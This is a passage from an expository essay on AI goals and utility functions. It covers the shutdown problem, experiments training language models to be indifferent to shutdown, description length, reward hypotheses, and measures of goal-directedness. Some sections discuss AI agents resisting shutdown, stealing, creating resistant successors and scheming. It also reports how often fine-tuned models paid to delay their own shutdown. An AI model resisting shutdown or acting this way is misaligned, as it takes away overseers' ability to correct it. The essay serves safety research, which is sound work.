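But the agent can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, it can earn $1 by working, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or get $2 by stealing, with a 99% chance. If it survives, it earns another $100 either way. Stealing brings in an extra dollar whether or not the agent is shut down early, so it steals, even though the user's expected gain is only $3, compared with $100 from honest work. Thornley answers that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to care about not stealing.

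The assumption that an agent expects to do worse by resisting shutdown can fail. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the off switch because the site is convenient. It might also treat successful resistance as evidence that it is powerful and will make more paperclips later. Thornley thinks that these cases will be rare, or that the resistance will be weak and easy to spot. Lacking a preference between earlier and later shutdown also doesn't stop the agent from creating other agents that resist it. Exact copies would share this lack of preference, while creating agents without it would probably require a separate training process, which people would have a chance to notice.

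Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the proposal makes agents less useful. In one example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which gives it time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but Thornley's agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer game offers a thousand times as many coins. Thorstad compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that not paying is better whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

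This is a real drawback, but it comes from the same disposition that is supposed to make the agent safe. Whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely other agents are to resist. Thorstad thinks an agent might well accept shutdown for simpler reasons. A dog may want to eat something it has found in the street but drop it when its owner says so. An agent might likewise want to stay on but still prefer to obey a request to shut down, either because it cares about human wishes or because the request suggests that carrying on would be harmful. Thornley would presumably welcome such an agent, since he designed his proposal as a backup in case training fails to produce one.

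### Training agents not to care how long they run

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley and colleagues, 2025) first tested the idea on simple agents that move around a grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to neural networks and language models. Both papers used a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agent plays the same game many times but can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't deliberately alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to pick a length at random and then do as well as possible in a run of that length.

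In the grid games, agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown, making the game longer. Their randomness score ranged from 0, for an agent that always chose the same length, to 1, for one that chose two lengths equally often. On games they had not seen in training, ordinary agents scored 0, while agents trained with the new reward scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm. The new agents also collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length, 74% against 67% and 64% for the ordinary agents. The researchers had not expected this and suggested that random choice kept the agents from fitting too closely to the training games.

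For language models, the team used 2,048 written scenarios. In one, the model analyses data for an economist. It can shut down after 50,000 steps, with work scoring 5 or 3 out of 10, or after 100,000 steps, with work scoring 9 or 7. The reward encourages it to choose at random between the 5 and the 9 and to avoid the weaker version at each length. In October 2026 the researchers found that the order of the options had partly caused their earlier language-model results, so they repeated the experiments with larger models and shuffled the options. On new scenarios, the four retrained models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for randomness, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning, and they nearly always chose the better work.

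A harder test is whether these models will avoid paying to delay shutdown, which the training scenarios never asked about directly. In one test scenario, a model has a 65% chance of early shutdown, with work that would score 3, and a 35% chance of late shutdown, with work that would score 9. It can spend time on a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25% but lowers both scores by 2. This raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximises its expected score will write the script. Thornley's theory says that a model with no preference between lengths won't. The corrected version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports how often each model paid to delay shutdown in 500 scenarios like this:

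| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.7% | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.4% | 86.1% | 66.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 94.4% | 75.4% |

All four models moved in the predicted direction, but the theory predicts a rate of zero, and even the best model paid about two-thirds of the time. When the gain from delaying shutdown was small, the rates fell further, to 45% for Qwen and 48% for Granite. Extra randomness alone would pull the rates towards 50% but not below it, so at least Qwen seems to have learned something more specific. However, the models only stated choices in short written scenarios, and none faced a real shutdown.

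### How preferences about conduct can fail

A preference about conduct can still give an agent a reason to acquire resources. Spare parts and a secure power supply are useful to a robot that wants to twitch as often as possible, and much less useful to one that only wants to twitch now. Similarly, an agent that wants to keep as many promises as possible has a reason to stay switched on. If it wants only never to break a promise, it can do so while switched off, at least if it hasn't promised to do anything later. Both preferences about promises are preferences about histories that include the agent's actions.

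An agent can also follow a rule while defeating its purpose. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 2*, a 2025 post by Byrnes, one commenter argued that even an agent that sincerely follows a rule will look for ways to achieve its other goals without breaking it. The agent would consider these good plans, even if we would call them loopholes. The commenter compared such rules to disgust at picking up insects, which a person may avoid by happily getting someone else to do it. Similarly, an AI system that objects to committing murder itself need not build a successor with the same objection. But if it wants more people to be alive, it has a reason to give its successor that goal.

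A second commenter replied that integrity isn't like disgust. If a client asked someone who deeply values honesty and loyalty to build a successor with the same values, that person would either try to do it properly or say that they weren't going to. The first commenter agreed that this could work, but only with the extra assumptions that the system wants to follow the client's wishes and will admit when it doesn't. Byrnes suggested a system that wants the world to keep a certain property at all times, such as people staying in power. Such a system has a reason to pass this preference on, because people would lose power whether the system or its successor seized it.

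Another worry is that a mixed system's desire for outcomes will override its rules. When the system reflects on its own motives, it may treat the rules as obstacles and remove them. Byrnes replied earlier that a plan to remove a preference scores badly by that preference. This is reasonable if the system recognises what it is doing and the preference carries enough weight, but the preference offers less protection against gradual or accidental changes. People seem to experience some rules as red tape they would gladly be rid of, but wanting to be kind to a partner as part of who they are. We don't know which of these a trained rule would resemble in an AI system.

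These preferences may not have to survive unlimited pressure. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that AI systems don't need long-term goals that we would be happy to see them pursue to extremes. According to the paper, this is most reassuring for systems of intermediate ability, which could help make later ones safe.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's view

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects future AI systems to scheme against people unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough, but he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because he thinks a powerful system could have a mixture of preferences. He originally wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to expect superintelligent systems to care only about future states, at least by default. His evidence included the essay on coherent decisions, which seemed to him to make sense only if utility functions rank future states.

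The first commenter called this a straw man. Yudkowsky usually makes clear what the agent in each example cares about. Robert, for instance, wants only to save lives. Yudkowsky also allows that someone might value the feeling of certainty while making a decision, which is not a preference about the distant future. Another commenter said utility functions in work by Yudkowsky's institute usually rank whole histories. A reader of Byrnes's 2021 post had made a similar point about the institute's paper on corrigibility, where the utility function depends on an action, an observation and a second action.

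Byrnes added a caveat to his post but remained unconvinced. He guessed that Yudkowsky would answer correctly if asked what a utility function can rank, but that he had not fully worked the answer into his thinking about AI risk. Yudkowsky did not take part in the exchange. I think the commenters are right that Yudkowsky's essay doesn't restrict utility functions to future states, but this doesn't strengthen his predictions about risk, because they still depend on what a system's utility function ranks highly.

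It also doesn't make Byrnes's proposal safe. The robot that hoards spare parts and the system that lets people switch it off can both have utility functions over histories, so safety depends on the content of the preference. One commenter who defended Yudkowsky argued to Byrnes that it isn't enough to say a safe preference about histories is possible, because anyone who tried to write one down might find it very complex, and therefore unlikely to emerge from training.

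## When a utility function is simple enough to write down

The usual measure of a utility function's simplicity is its description length, the number of bits in the shortest full statement of it in some fixed language. "The number of paperclips in the world at the end" takes one line of English. A function that gives an unrelated number to every possible arrangement of matter would take more paper than exists to write down. Claim (b), that a simple utility function predicts what a system will do in new situations, needs a function closer in length to the paperclip one.

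Description length depends on the language. English has a word for paperclips, but in a language that could mention only the positions of particles, we would have to define steel wire and distinguish paperclips from hairpins. A program in one general-purpose programming language will run in another if we put a translator in front of it, so the description lengths in the two languages never differ by more than the length of a translator. This difference hardly matters when we compare functions that take billions of bits, but it can matter a great deal for short ones. In the earlier example of a robot that might switch itself off, a utility function that rewards only Off took 10 bits to describe, and one that rewards only one of the rooms took 12. A different language could reverse both that order and the prediction about what the robot will do.

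No program can find the shortest description of every utility function. A short description proves that a function is simple, but we can't conclude that a function is complex just because we haven't found one. We can still show that most functions have no short description. Suppose a utility function assigns 0 or 1 to each of n outcomes, so that listing its values takes n bits. There are 2^n such functions, but fewer than 2^(n−10) descriptions shorter than n − 10 bits. So fewer than one in a thousand of these functions have a description more than 10 bits shorter than the list of their values.

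### A thousand numbers instead of half a million choices

In a comment on his essay, Shah suggested seeing von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a way to compress a description of choices. N outcomes form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so describing an agent's choices between 1,000 outcomes takes 499,500 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the 1,000 outcomes can replace them. The saving is far larger for lotteries over those outcomes, because there are infinitely many lotteries. If the agent obeys the axioms, 1,000 numbers, one utility for each outcome, still determine every choice. But the theorem doesn't restrict those numbers, so they may be unrelated to one another.

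The saving is much less useful when outcomes are histories. An agent with two possible actions and two possible observations has four possibilities at each step, and after 20 steps there are

4^20 ≈ 1.1 trillion

histories. After 100 steps there are about 10^60, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A table with one number for each history is a utility function, but nobody could store it.

A commenter on Shah's essay argued that a policy whose responses to different histories were all unrelated would need a lookup table larger than the universe, so the AI systems we build must be simpler than that. Shah replied that a randomly twitching robot is also easy to build, so a system can be simple enough to build without having a goal.

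A very short utility function may add nothing to a plain description of the behaviour. "One point for each left twitch" fits a robot that always twitches left, but "it always twitches left" is just as short. By contrast, the rules of chess and the aim of checkmate fit on a few pages, and with enough searching we can use them to predict a strong player's moves in positions nobody has seen before. A list of the player's moves in every position would be far longer.

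### Simple goals and goals about states

A goal about final states need not be simple, and a goal about histories need not be complex:

| | Short description | Almost certainly no short description |
|---|---|---|
| Final states | The more paperclips at the end, the better | A warehouse has 100 shelves, each full or empty, and a coin toss decides whether each final arrangement is worth 0 or 1 |
| Histories | Someone reads a certain book every year for a thousand years | A coin toss decides whether each of the 1.1 trillion 20-step histories is worth 0 or 1 |

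The warehouse function takes about 10^30 bits, while the random function over histories takes 1.1 trillion, which would fit on a large memory card.

Some predictions depend on a goal being about states, and others depend on it being simple. Suppose a robot with the warehouse goal can rearrange the shelves freely. If it switches off immediately, there is an even chance that the present arrangement is worth 0. If it stays on, it can almost certainly reach an arrangement worth 1. So it has some reason to stay on, as Turner's results would suggest, even though its goal is extremely complex. But we can't predict which shelves it will fill, whereas if we know that a robot has the simple goal of making paperclips, we can also predict that it will look for wire.

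Simple goals about histories vary more in the behaviour they encourage. An agent that wants people to read a book every year has reasons to protect the book, its readers and probably itself for a thousand years, unlike an agent that only wants to twitch now.

### One remembered bit

The book goal comes from Ngo. A snapshot of the thousandth year doesn't show whether anyone read the book in year 412, and any surviving records may be false. Recording whether anyone read the book in each of the 1,000 years would take 1,000 bits.

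The author's goal of having a reader every year needs only one extra bit in the description of the world-state. The bit starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 in the first year without a reader. Her goal is then a final state in which the bit is 1, which is a goal about states and is still short.

We can turn any goal about histories into a goal about states if the state records enough of the history. For the agent with four possibilities at each step, a full record of 20 steps takes only 40 bits. But there are 1.1 trillion possible records, so the table of utilities is as long as before. The book goal becomes a short goal about states because nearly everything else in the history is irrelevant once we know whether a year has been missed.

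The remembered bit has to be part of the definition of the outcome. If it were a physical switch in a library, an agent that wanted it set to 1 could glue it in place and let people forget the book. Ben's GPS track had the same weakness.

### Goals that break down into rewards

In reinforcement learning, designers usually express a goal as a Markov reward, a number given at each step that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The agent adds up these numbers over time. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that sums of rewards can express everything we mean by goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2023) specifies exactly which preferences sums of Markov rewards can express.

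A finite history is a sequence of steps, each consisting of an observation and an action. If preferences between lotteries over finite histories satisfy the four VNM axioms, some utility function u over histories represents them. We can then always define the reward for each step as the amount it adds to u, but that reward may depend on everything that came before the step, so it may not be a Markov reward.

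To get one, Bowling and colleagues added a fifth axiom. Take any two histories, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires this to multiply the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

The axiom constrains preferences directly, without assuming that utilities exist. If γ(t) is 1, for example, the agent must be indifferent between a coin toss that gives either "t, then A" or B and one that gives either "t, then B" or A. The step t is equally likely in both, so the agent must not mind which history it delays.

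Their theorem says that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward r(t) for each step such that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every history h. One direction of the proof is short. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t on its own. The fifth axiom then turns into this formula. If we apply the formula repeatedly, the utility of a whole history becomes a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the factors from earlier steps. An agent with two observations and two actions has only four kinds of step, so four rewards and four factors replace the 1.1 trillion numbers.

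The book goal satisfies the fifth axiom if the factor can vary. If a year with a reader has a reward of 0 and a factor of 1, and a year without one has a reward of −1 and a factor of 0, then the first missed year subtracts one point and cancels all later rewards. A thousand years with a reader every year scores 0, and any other thousand years scores −1. The factors replace the remembered bit, since their product stays at 1 until the first missed year and is 0 from then on. A single fixed factor, which designers often use in practice, would not work because the factor has to cancel all later differences after a missed year but preserve them after a successful one.

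A robot that should press two buttons, left and right, in either order has a goal that fails the axiom. "Left, right" and "right, left" each have utility 1, and pressing the same button twice has utility 0. If the robot has pressed left, it should press right next, so the axiom requires that right on its own has a higher utility than left. If it has pressed right, it should press left next, which requires the reverse. No rewards and factors fit both cases. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar example with two states and note that adding to the state solves the problem. For the robot, it is enough to add one bit that records the first button.

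Some goals that are easy to state fail at an earlier point. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible on average while keeping its average safety score at 0 or above. A fast ride earns 1 and scores −1 for safety, and a slow ride earns 0 and scores +1. The company prefers tossing a coin between fast and slow to always driving fast, because always driving fast breaks the safety rule. Now mix each option half and half with driving slowly:

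- The coin toss becomes a 25% chance of a fast ride, which earns 0.25 on average.
- Always driving fast becomes a 50% chance of a fast ride, which earns 0.5 and has an average safety score of exactly 0.

The company now prefers the second option. Its preference reversed even though both options changed in the same way, which violates independence. So no utility function over rides represents the company's rule, although the rule can be stated in one sentence. Bowling and colleagues use the same numbers to show that goals with this kind of constraint can fall outside their theorem.

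A Markov reward isn't necessarily short either. A camera with 1,000 black-and-white pixels can produce 2^1000 different images, and the reward could be different for each. For real cameras and text, designers often can't write the reward down, so they train a neural network to calculate it.

### Explicit functions can be very large

Learned reward models are a good test of Shah's expectation that an explicitly represented utility function would be relatively simple. That expectation was the first step in his argument from claim (c), that a system consults such a function, to goal-directed behaviour.

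To train a chatbot, developers often show people two answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. They use these choices to train a network, called a reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher number. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this method and several related ones assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well. The reward model is explicit, in that engineers can run it by itself on any answer. But it is often a large language model with billions of parameters. A model with 6 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 12 gigabytes.

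Developers usually train the chatbot with the reward model and then leave the reward model out of the finished product, but they can also keep it. For example, the chatbot might write 16 answers to each question, and the system would send the one the reward model scores highest. Claim (c) is then literally true of the whole system, even though nobody could write its utility function on paper. That function ranks answers, which are the system's own actions, so we can't infer from it that the system cares about anything that happens after it replies.

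The 12 gigabytes are only an upper limit on description length, since the training program and its data might be a shorter description. We could also describe the reward model roughly as "how much people would like this answer", if we use a language that already has words for people and their tastes. That phrase may predict most of the model's scores, but it will not predict its mistakes, such as a high score for a long, confident answer that is wrong. A system that searches for the highest score will tend to find such mistakes, so the short description may fail when the system searches hardest.

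A weaker version of Shah's first step still holds. An explicit utility function has to fit in the machine's memory, and a reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared before. A reward model therefore can't be a lookup table of all possible answers and must have learned some regularities. But a function that fits on a hard drive can still be far too complex for us to predict much from it.

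The second step, from a simple utility function to goal-directed behaviour, also has exceptions. A program could contain the rule "one point for a left twitch at this step", use it to choose its actions and twitch left for ever. Shah allowed for this by saying only that goal-directed behaviour would follow most of the time. How often it does depends on which utility functions people write into their systems, and people rarely want a system that only twitches.

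### Maximising takes time

An agent may have a short utility function and still be unable to maximise it. Levine considers it a serious drawback that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power to update the agent's beliefs exactly and search an exponentially large space of trajectories. A computer that checked a billion trajectories per second would get through the 1.1 trillion 20-step trajectories in 18 minutes, but would need about 38 million years for 40 steps.

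Some utility functions let an agent find the best actions without listing every possible history. If the goal breaks down into Markov rewards and there are few states, the agent can start from the last step, work out the best action in each state and move backwards. This shortcut fails when the utility function is an arbitrary table of histories, because any history the agent skips might be the best one.

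The economist Modibo Camara studied when such shortcuts work. Suppose a shopper has to decide whether to buy each of 40 items, which makes about 1.1 trillion possible baskets. If a basket's value is just the sum of its items' values, the shopper can make 40 separate decisions. But butter may be worth more with bread, and if items can interact in arbitrary ways, the shopper may have to compare whole baskets.

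*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) adds a requirement to the expected utility axioms that rules out only behaviour computer scientists believe to be fundamentally hard to compute. An agent that meets this requirement and the axioms will look as though it makes its decisions separately or in limited groups, which economists call choice bracketing. Equivalently, according to Camara's research statement, maximising expected utility is intractable unless the utility function is separable in a strong sense. Most utility functions do not meet this condition when decisions have many dimensions, according to Camara's work on high-dimensional decision theory.

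This is evidence both for and against claim (b). If an AI system maximised expected utility across a wide range of complicated decisions, its utility function would need a special structure, which would make the system easier to predict. But if its designers give it an objective without that structure, it can't maximise that objective exactly with the computing power it has. Camara also shows that an agent with limited computing power can be objectively better off if it uses rules of thumb that would look irrational to an observer. So pressure to perform well could push a system away from the VNM axioms, contrary to the coherence argument. These results concern exact maximisation, though, and a system that usually gets close to the best result may still be easy to predict from its objective.

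### A goal that no program can check

For some goals, giving a program more time wouldn't help it calculate the utility. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) gives the example of an agent with a button. The agent gets a utility of 10 if it pushes the button on any day, and −10 if it never does. We can record a future as a string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the push and 0 on all other days. A program can read the string until it finds a 1, then print 10. But if the agent never pushes the button, the string is all zeros and the program runs for ever, because it can't stop and print −10 when a later digit might be a 1.

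The goal "push the button eventually" is easy to state in English, but no program computes its utility function, so it has a description length in English but not in a programming language. A program can read only a finite part of an endless future before it must stop, so a computable utility function can't depend much on what happens in the very distant future. A related limit applies to what agents can learn. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that an agent can learn to do nearly as well as possible, with high probability, on any objective that is continuous in a suitably strong sense. Earlier work had shown that this is impossible for a family of goals about endless futures that includes the button goal.

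Demski used the button to argue against what he called reductive utility, the view that a rational agent's utility function computes a number from a complete physical description of the universe. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, its utility function has to compute beauty from quarks. Even the utility function for "more paperclips" would then be long, and the agent would need to know the final laws of physics before it could have a goal.

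He preferred the framework of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns utilities directly to events it can think about, such as "I push the button this week", and never has to evaluate a whole universe. The utilities only have to be consistent, meaning that if an event can happen in several ways, its utility must be the average of the utilities of those ways, weighted by their probabilities.

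Suppose the agent with the button starts with a 1/4 chance of pushing it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, which leaves a 1/2 chance that it never will. Its expected utility is 0. If it doesn't push the button on the first day, the chance that it ever will falls to 1/3, and its expected utility falls to

1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × (−10) ≈ −3.3.

After a second day without a push, the figure is −6. Each update is quick to compute, although no program could compute the utility of an endless future. An agent that reasoned like this would push the button immediately and get 10.

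A reviewer of the post thought that the problem with physics was real but the case for uncomputable goals was weak. The updates are easy here only because the probabilities are convenient. If instead someone picks a computer program at random, and the button goes down when the program stops, if it ever does, we can simulate this day by day, but no program can compute the probability that the button ever goes down. The reviewer also argued that other theories can handle a changing picture of physics without giving up utility functions. Demski later accepted that he had set up a false dichotomy for illustration, and that someone could believe in utility functions over worlds without requiring them to be computable.

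The part of the argument about events is the useful one for the paperclip maker. "More paperclips" is again a short description of its goal if we use the system's own concepts, but we can use that description only if we know what the system counts as a paperclip.

In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild gives conditions under which an agent has a computable utility function that an observer can work out from its preferences. The theorem requires that the preferences satisfy the VNM axioms and vary continuously, and that, for any simple gamble, a program can list everything the agent ranks above it and everything the agent ranks below it. The theorem doesn't cover the agent with the button, because its preferences aren't continuous. Lopez-Wild leaves open how long the calculation would take, and a computable function can still be far too long to write down.

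## How to tell a system with a goal from one merely describable as having one

To test claim (b), we can fit a simple utility function to a system's behaviour in some situations, then see how well the same function predicts its behaviour in others. If the claim is true, the function should predict better than a description of about the same length that doesn't mention a goal.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has returned to its dock every evening for a month. This record fits a vacuum with the goal of reaching the dock before its battery runs out, but it also fits one that just retraces its route when the battery falls to 20%. If someone leaves a chair on the route, we would expect the vacuum to go around it if it has the goal, but to hit it if it is only following the rule. Seeing what it does that evening can tell us more about which explanation is right than a month of evenings with a clear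 route.

### One mouse, four explanations

A system's behaviour depends on both its goal and how it pursues that goal, but an observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word "planner" for whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including any biases and mistakes. If we can choose the planner freely, every reward function fits every policy.

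Imagine a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left end on some days and at the right end on others. The mouse always walks to the cheese. Each of these combinations fits:

| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for reaching the cheese | Takes the route with the highest total reward |
| −1 for reaching the cheese | Takes the route with the lowest total reward |
| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and walks towards the cheese |
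| 1 for each step the mouse in fact takes, 0 for any other | Takes the step with the highest immediate reward |

The planner that ignores the reward would behave the same whether the reward was for sleeping or for singing. Rewarding the mouse for each step it actually takes repeats Shah's construction.

When several explanations fit the same behaviour, we would normally choose the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann showed why that doesn't work here. A program can run the shortest combination of planner and reward that produces a person's behaviour, obtain the policy, and then add a short instruction such as "ignore the reward and do this". An explanation in which the reward plays no part is therefore never much longer than the shortest one. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also takes only a few bits and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

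A sensible explanation of human behaviour, by contrast, has to identify which choices are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The explanation must specify the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that such details make the sensible explanation longer than the empty ones. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that no amount of observation can supply these.

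The argument concerns machines that learn what people want in order to help them. It would be a disaster if such a machine got the sign of the reward wrong. Whatever policy the machine adopts, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the maximum possible, and people's behaviour alone can't rule that function out.

The result is less damaging for prediction. A mouse that hates cheese and always picks the worst route will go wherever a cheese-loving mouse with good judgement goes, so we don't need to tell them apart to predict what they will do. The other two explanations do matter for prediction. If a barrier forces the mouse to walk away from the cheese before it can reach it, a mouse that wants cheese should take the detour, while one that always walks towards cheese should get stuck at the barrier. The list of rewarded steps doesn't cover barriers.

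Someone who already knew what the mouse does at barriers could change the rule and the list to fit. Armstrong and Mindermann assume such an observer, who knows the whole policy and so has nothing left to predict. The test of claim (b) avoids part of this problem because we have to fix the explanation before we see the new behaviour.

It can still be hard to tell a mistake from a preference. If the mouse stays put whenever the far end is dark, it may dislike the dark or it may just see badly. A stronger-smelling cheese would help separate these explanations, but only if we assume that a mouse with poor eyesight would follow its nose, and that assumption may be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how far an agent may depart from the standard models of behaviour before an observer who relies on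 those models draws false conclusions about its reward.

### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires when this helps us to predict it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a calculation that compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. A "device" maps what it senses to what it does, while an "agent" chooses actions that serve some goal. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its two descriptions are about equally long. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is shorter than a list of its millions of arbitrary-looking numerical settings.

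The calculation starts by assigning a probability of one half to each explanation, that the system is a device or that it is an agent. It then computes the probability of the observed actions under each, averaging over many possible devices for the first and many possible goals for the second. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices reacted only to the square in front and the last move made. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which allows about 10^14 different rules. Their agents had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and took a best step most of the time. The table shows a penalty for each explanation, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual path. Lower is better, and a gap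 of 7 means one explanation made the path about 1,000 times as probable as the other.

| Path of the triangle | Penalty as a device | Penalty as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
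| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle that took almost twice as long as necessary still counts as an agent, because a simple reaction rule would hardly ever have got it to its destination. The triangle that seemed to switch goals counts as an agent only because the researchers allowed for occasional switches. Without that allowance, its penalty as an agent rises to 92.1 and it is classified as a device.

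The random triangle shows a weakness of the method. Because the method compares only two explanations, device and agent, it can favour one even when both predict worse than chance. It gives the triangle a 92% probability of being a device, but assigning equal probability to all four moves at every step would have produced a penalty of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is lower than the penalty for either explanation.

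The comparison also depends on which devices we allow. If a device can be any computer program, some devices plan, and describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of a planning program to the description. Orseau and colleagues considered counting running time as well, which would penalise devices that plan. But then nearly everything might look like an agent, because the agent explanation would not be penalised for the time its planning takes. They suggested an extra penalty on goals to compensate.

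A reply to Shah's 2018 essay proposed a similar definition, under which a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected utility maximiser. By this standard, the twitching robot isn't goal-directed, because a program that always predicts another twitch is much shorter than one that predicts each twitch by modelling the whole world.

Shah thought this captured something about how we use the word "goal" but didn't work as an argument about risk. Many people's best model of their laptop is that it is trying to do something, but that model is a poor one, and they needn't worry that the laptop will take over the world. Shah therefore distinguished between attributing a goal to a system because we know too little to model it better and doing so because the goal predicts its behaviour precisely, and only the second tells us much about the system.

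Another commenter doubted that the definition would help answer the questions people care about, such as whether a proposed system would deceive its operators. To apply the definition, we would have to work out how the system behaves and compare that with the behaviour of many possible maximisers. By then we would probably already know whether it deceives anyone.

### How much better than guessing

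*Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, measures a goal's predictions against random guessing, which is the baseline that the random triangle needed. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start with a utility function and ask what an agent would do if it pursued that function with a given level of skill and was otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, the probability of each action is then proportional to

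exp(β × expected utility of the action).

If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. The larger β is, the more reliably it picks the best action. For a choice between n actions, MEG is the average value of

log(probability the model gave to the action taken) − log(1/n),

using whichever β makes this average highest. When there are several decisions, the terms add up.

In their example, a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The utility function assigns 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. With β = ln 2, the model gives a move towards the cheese a probability of

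2 / (2 + 1/2) = 0.8,

which matches the mouse. The average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing would give ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since β may be negative. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed mouse, it is just as predictable.

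A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, finds the cheese half the time. No utility function that depends only on the cheese predicts its moves better than guessing, so it scores 0. But if the utility function may refer to the mouse's own movements, one that rewards going left predicts them perfectly, and the mouse scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every policy without randomness gets the maximum score if the function can refer to its own actions. For the same reason, they say, there would be little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. Whoever uses MEG therefore has to choose what the goal might be about, and a low score may only mean that they chose the wrong thing.

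A system may also score highly for a goal that is only a means to another. If it can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its MEG for tomorrow's state is always at least as high as its MEG for next week's. Evidence of a long-term goal should therefore show up early, but a high score for tomorrow's state doesn't reveal the system's ultimate goal.

The researchers tested the measure on a grid of 40 squares, where an agent has to get from one top corner to the other without stepping onto a cliff between them, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. They scored policies against the true reward and searched for the best-fitting utility function with a small neural network that could rank the squares in almost any way.

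Both scores fell towards zero as an optimal policy was made to take wrong steps more often. But at the lowest error rate, 10%, the true reward scored only 2.4, while the best function the search found scored 26.1. The function that best predicted the policy was therefore very different from the reward that had produced it. A likely reason is that the policy made mistakes as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, whereas in MEG's model mistakes are rarer where they lose more reward.

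In a second experiment, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge of the corner and calculated an optimal policy for each size. The true reward's score fell from 37.8 with one square to 18.9 with four, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it. The score of the best function the search found stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained them better than the real one. With a single goal square, the best function found scored only 34.3, less than the true reward, so the search had probably missed the best one.

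MEG measures fit only in the situations where the behaviour was recorded, so it doesn't test claim (b) on its own. It also doesn't penalise long utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score can change with the situation, and suggest that repeating the measurement after deliberately changing the environment might distinguish true goals from ones that merely coincide with them.

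Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that changing an agent's circumstances and observing its behaviour will ever settle whether it has a particular goal. A mouse that goes for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can swap the cheese for cream cheese or delay the meal, but each answer leaves finer distinctions open. Other agents make the problem harder. If one mouse sees another walk away from the smell of cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property that we can measure, and that a goal-directedness score only shows how well a formal model fits a system.

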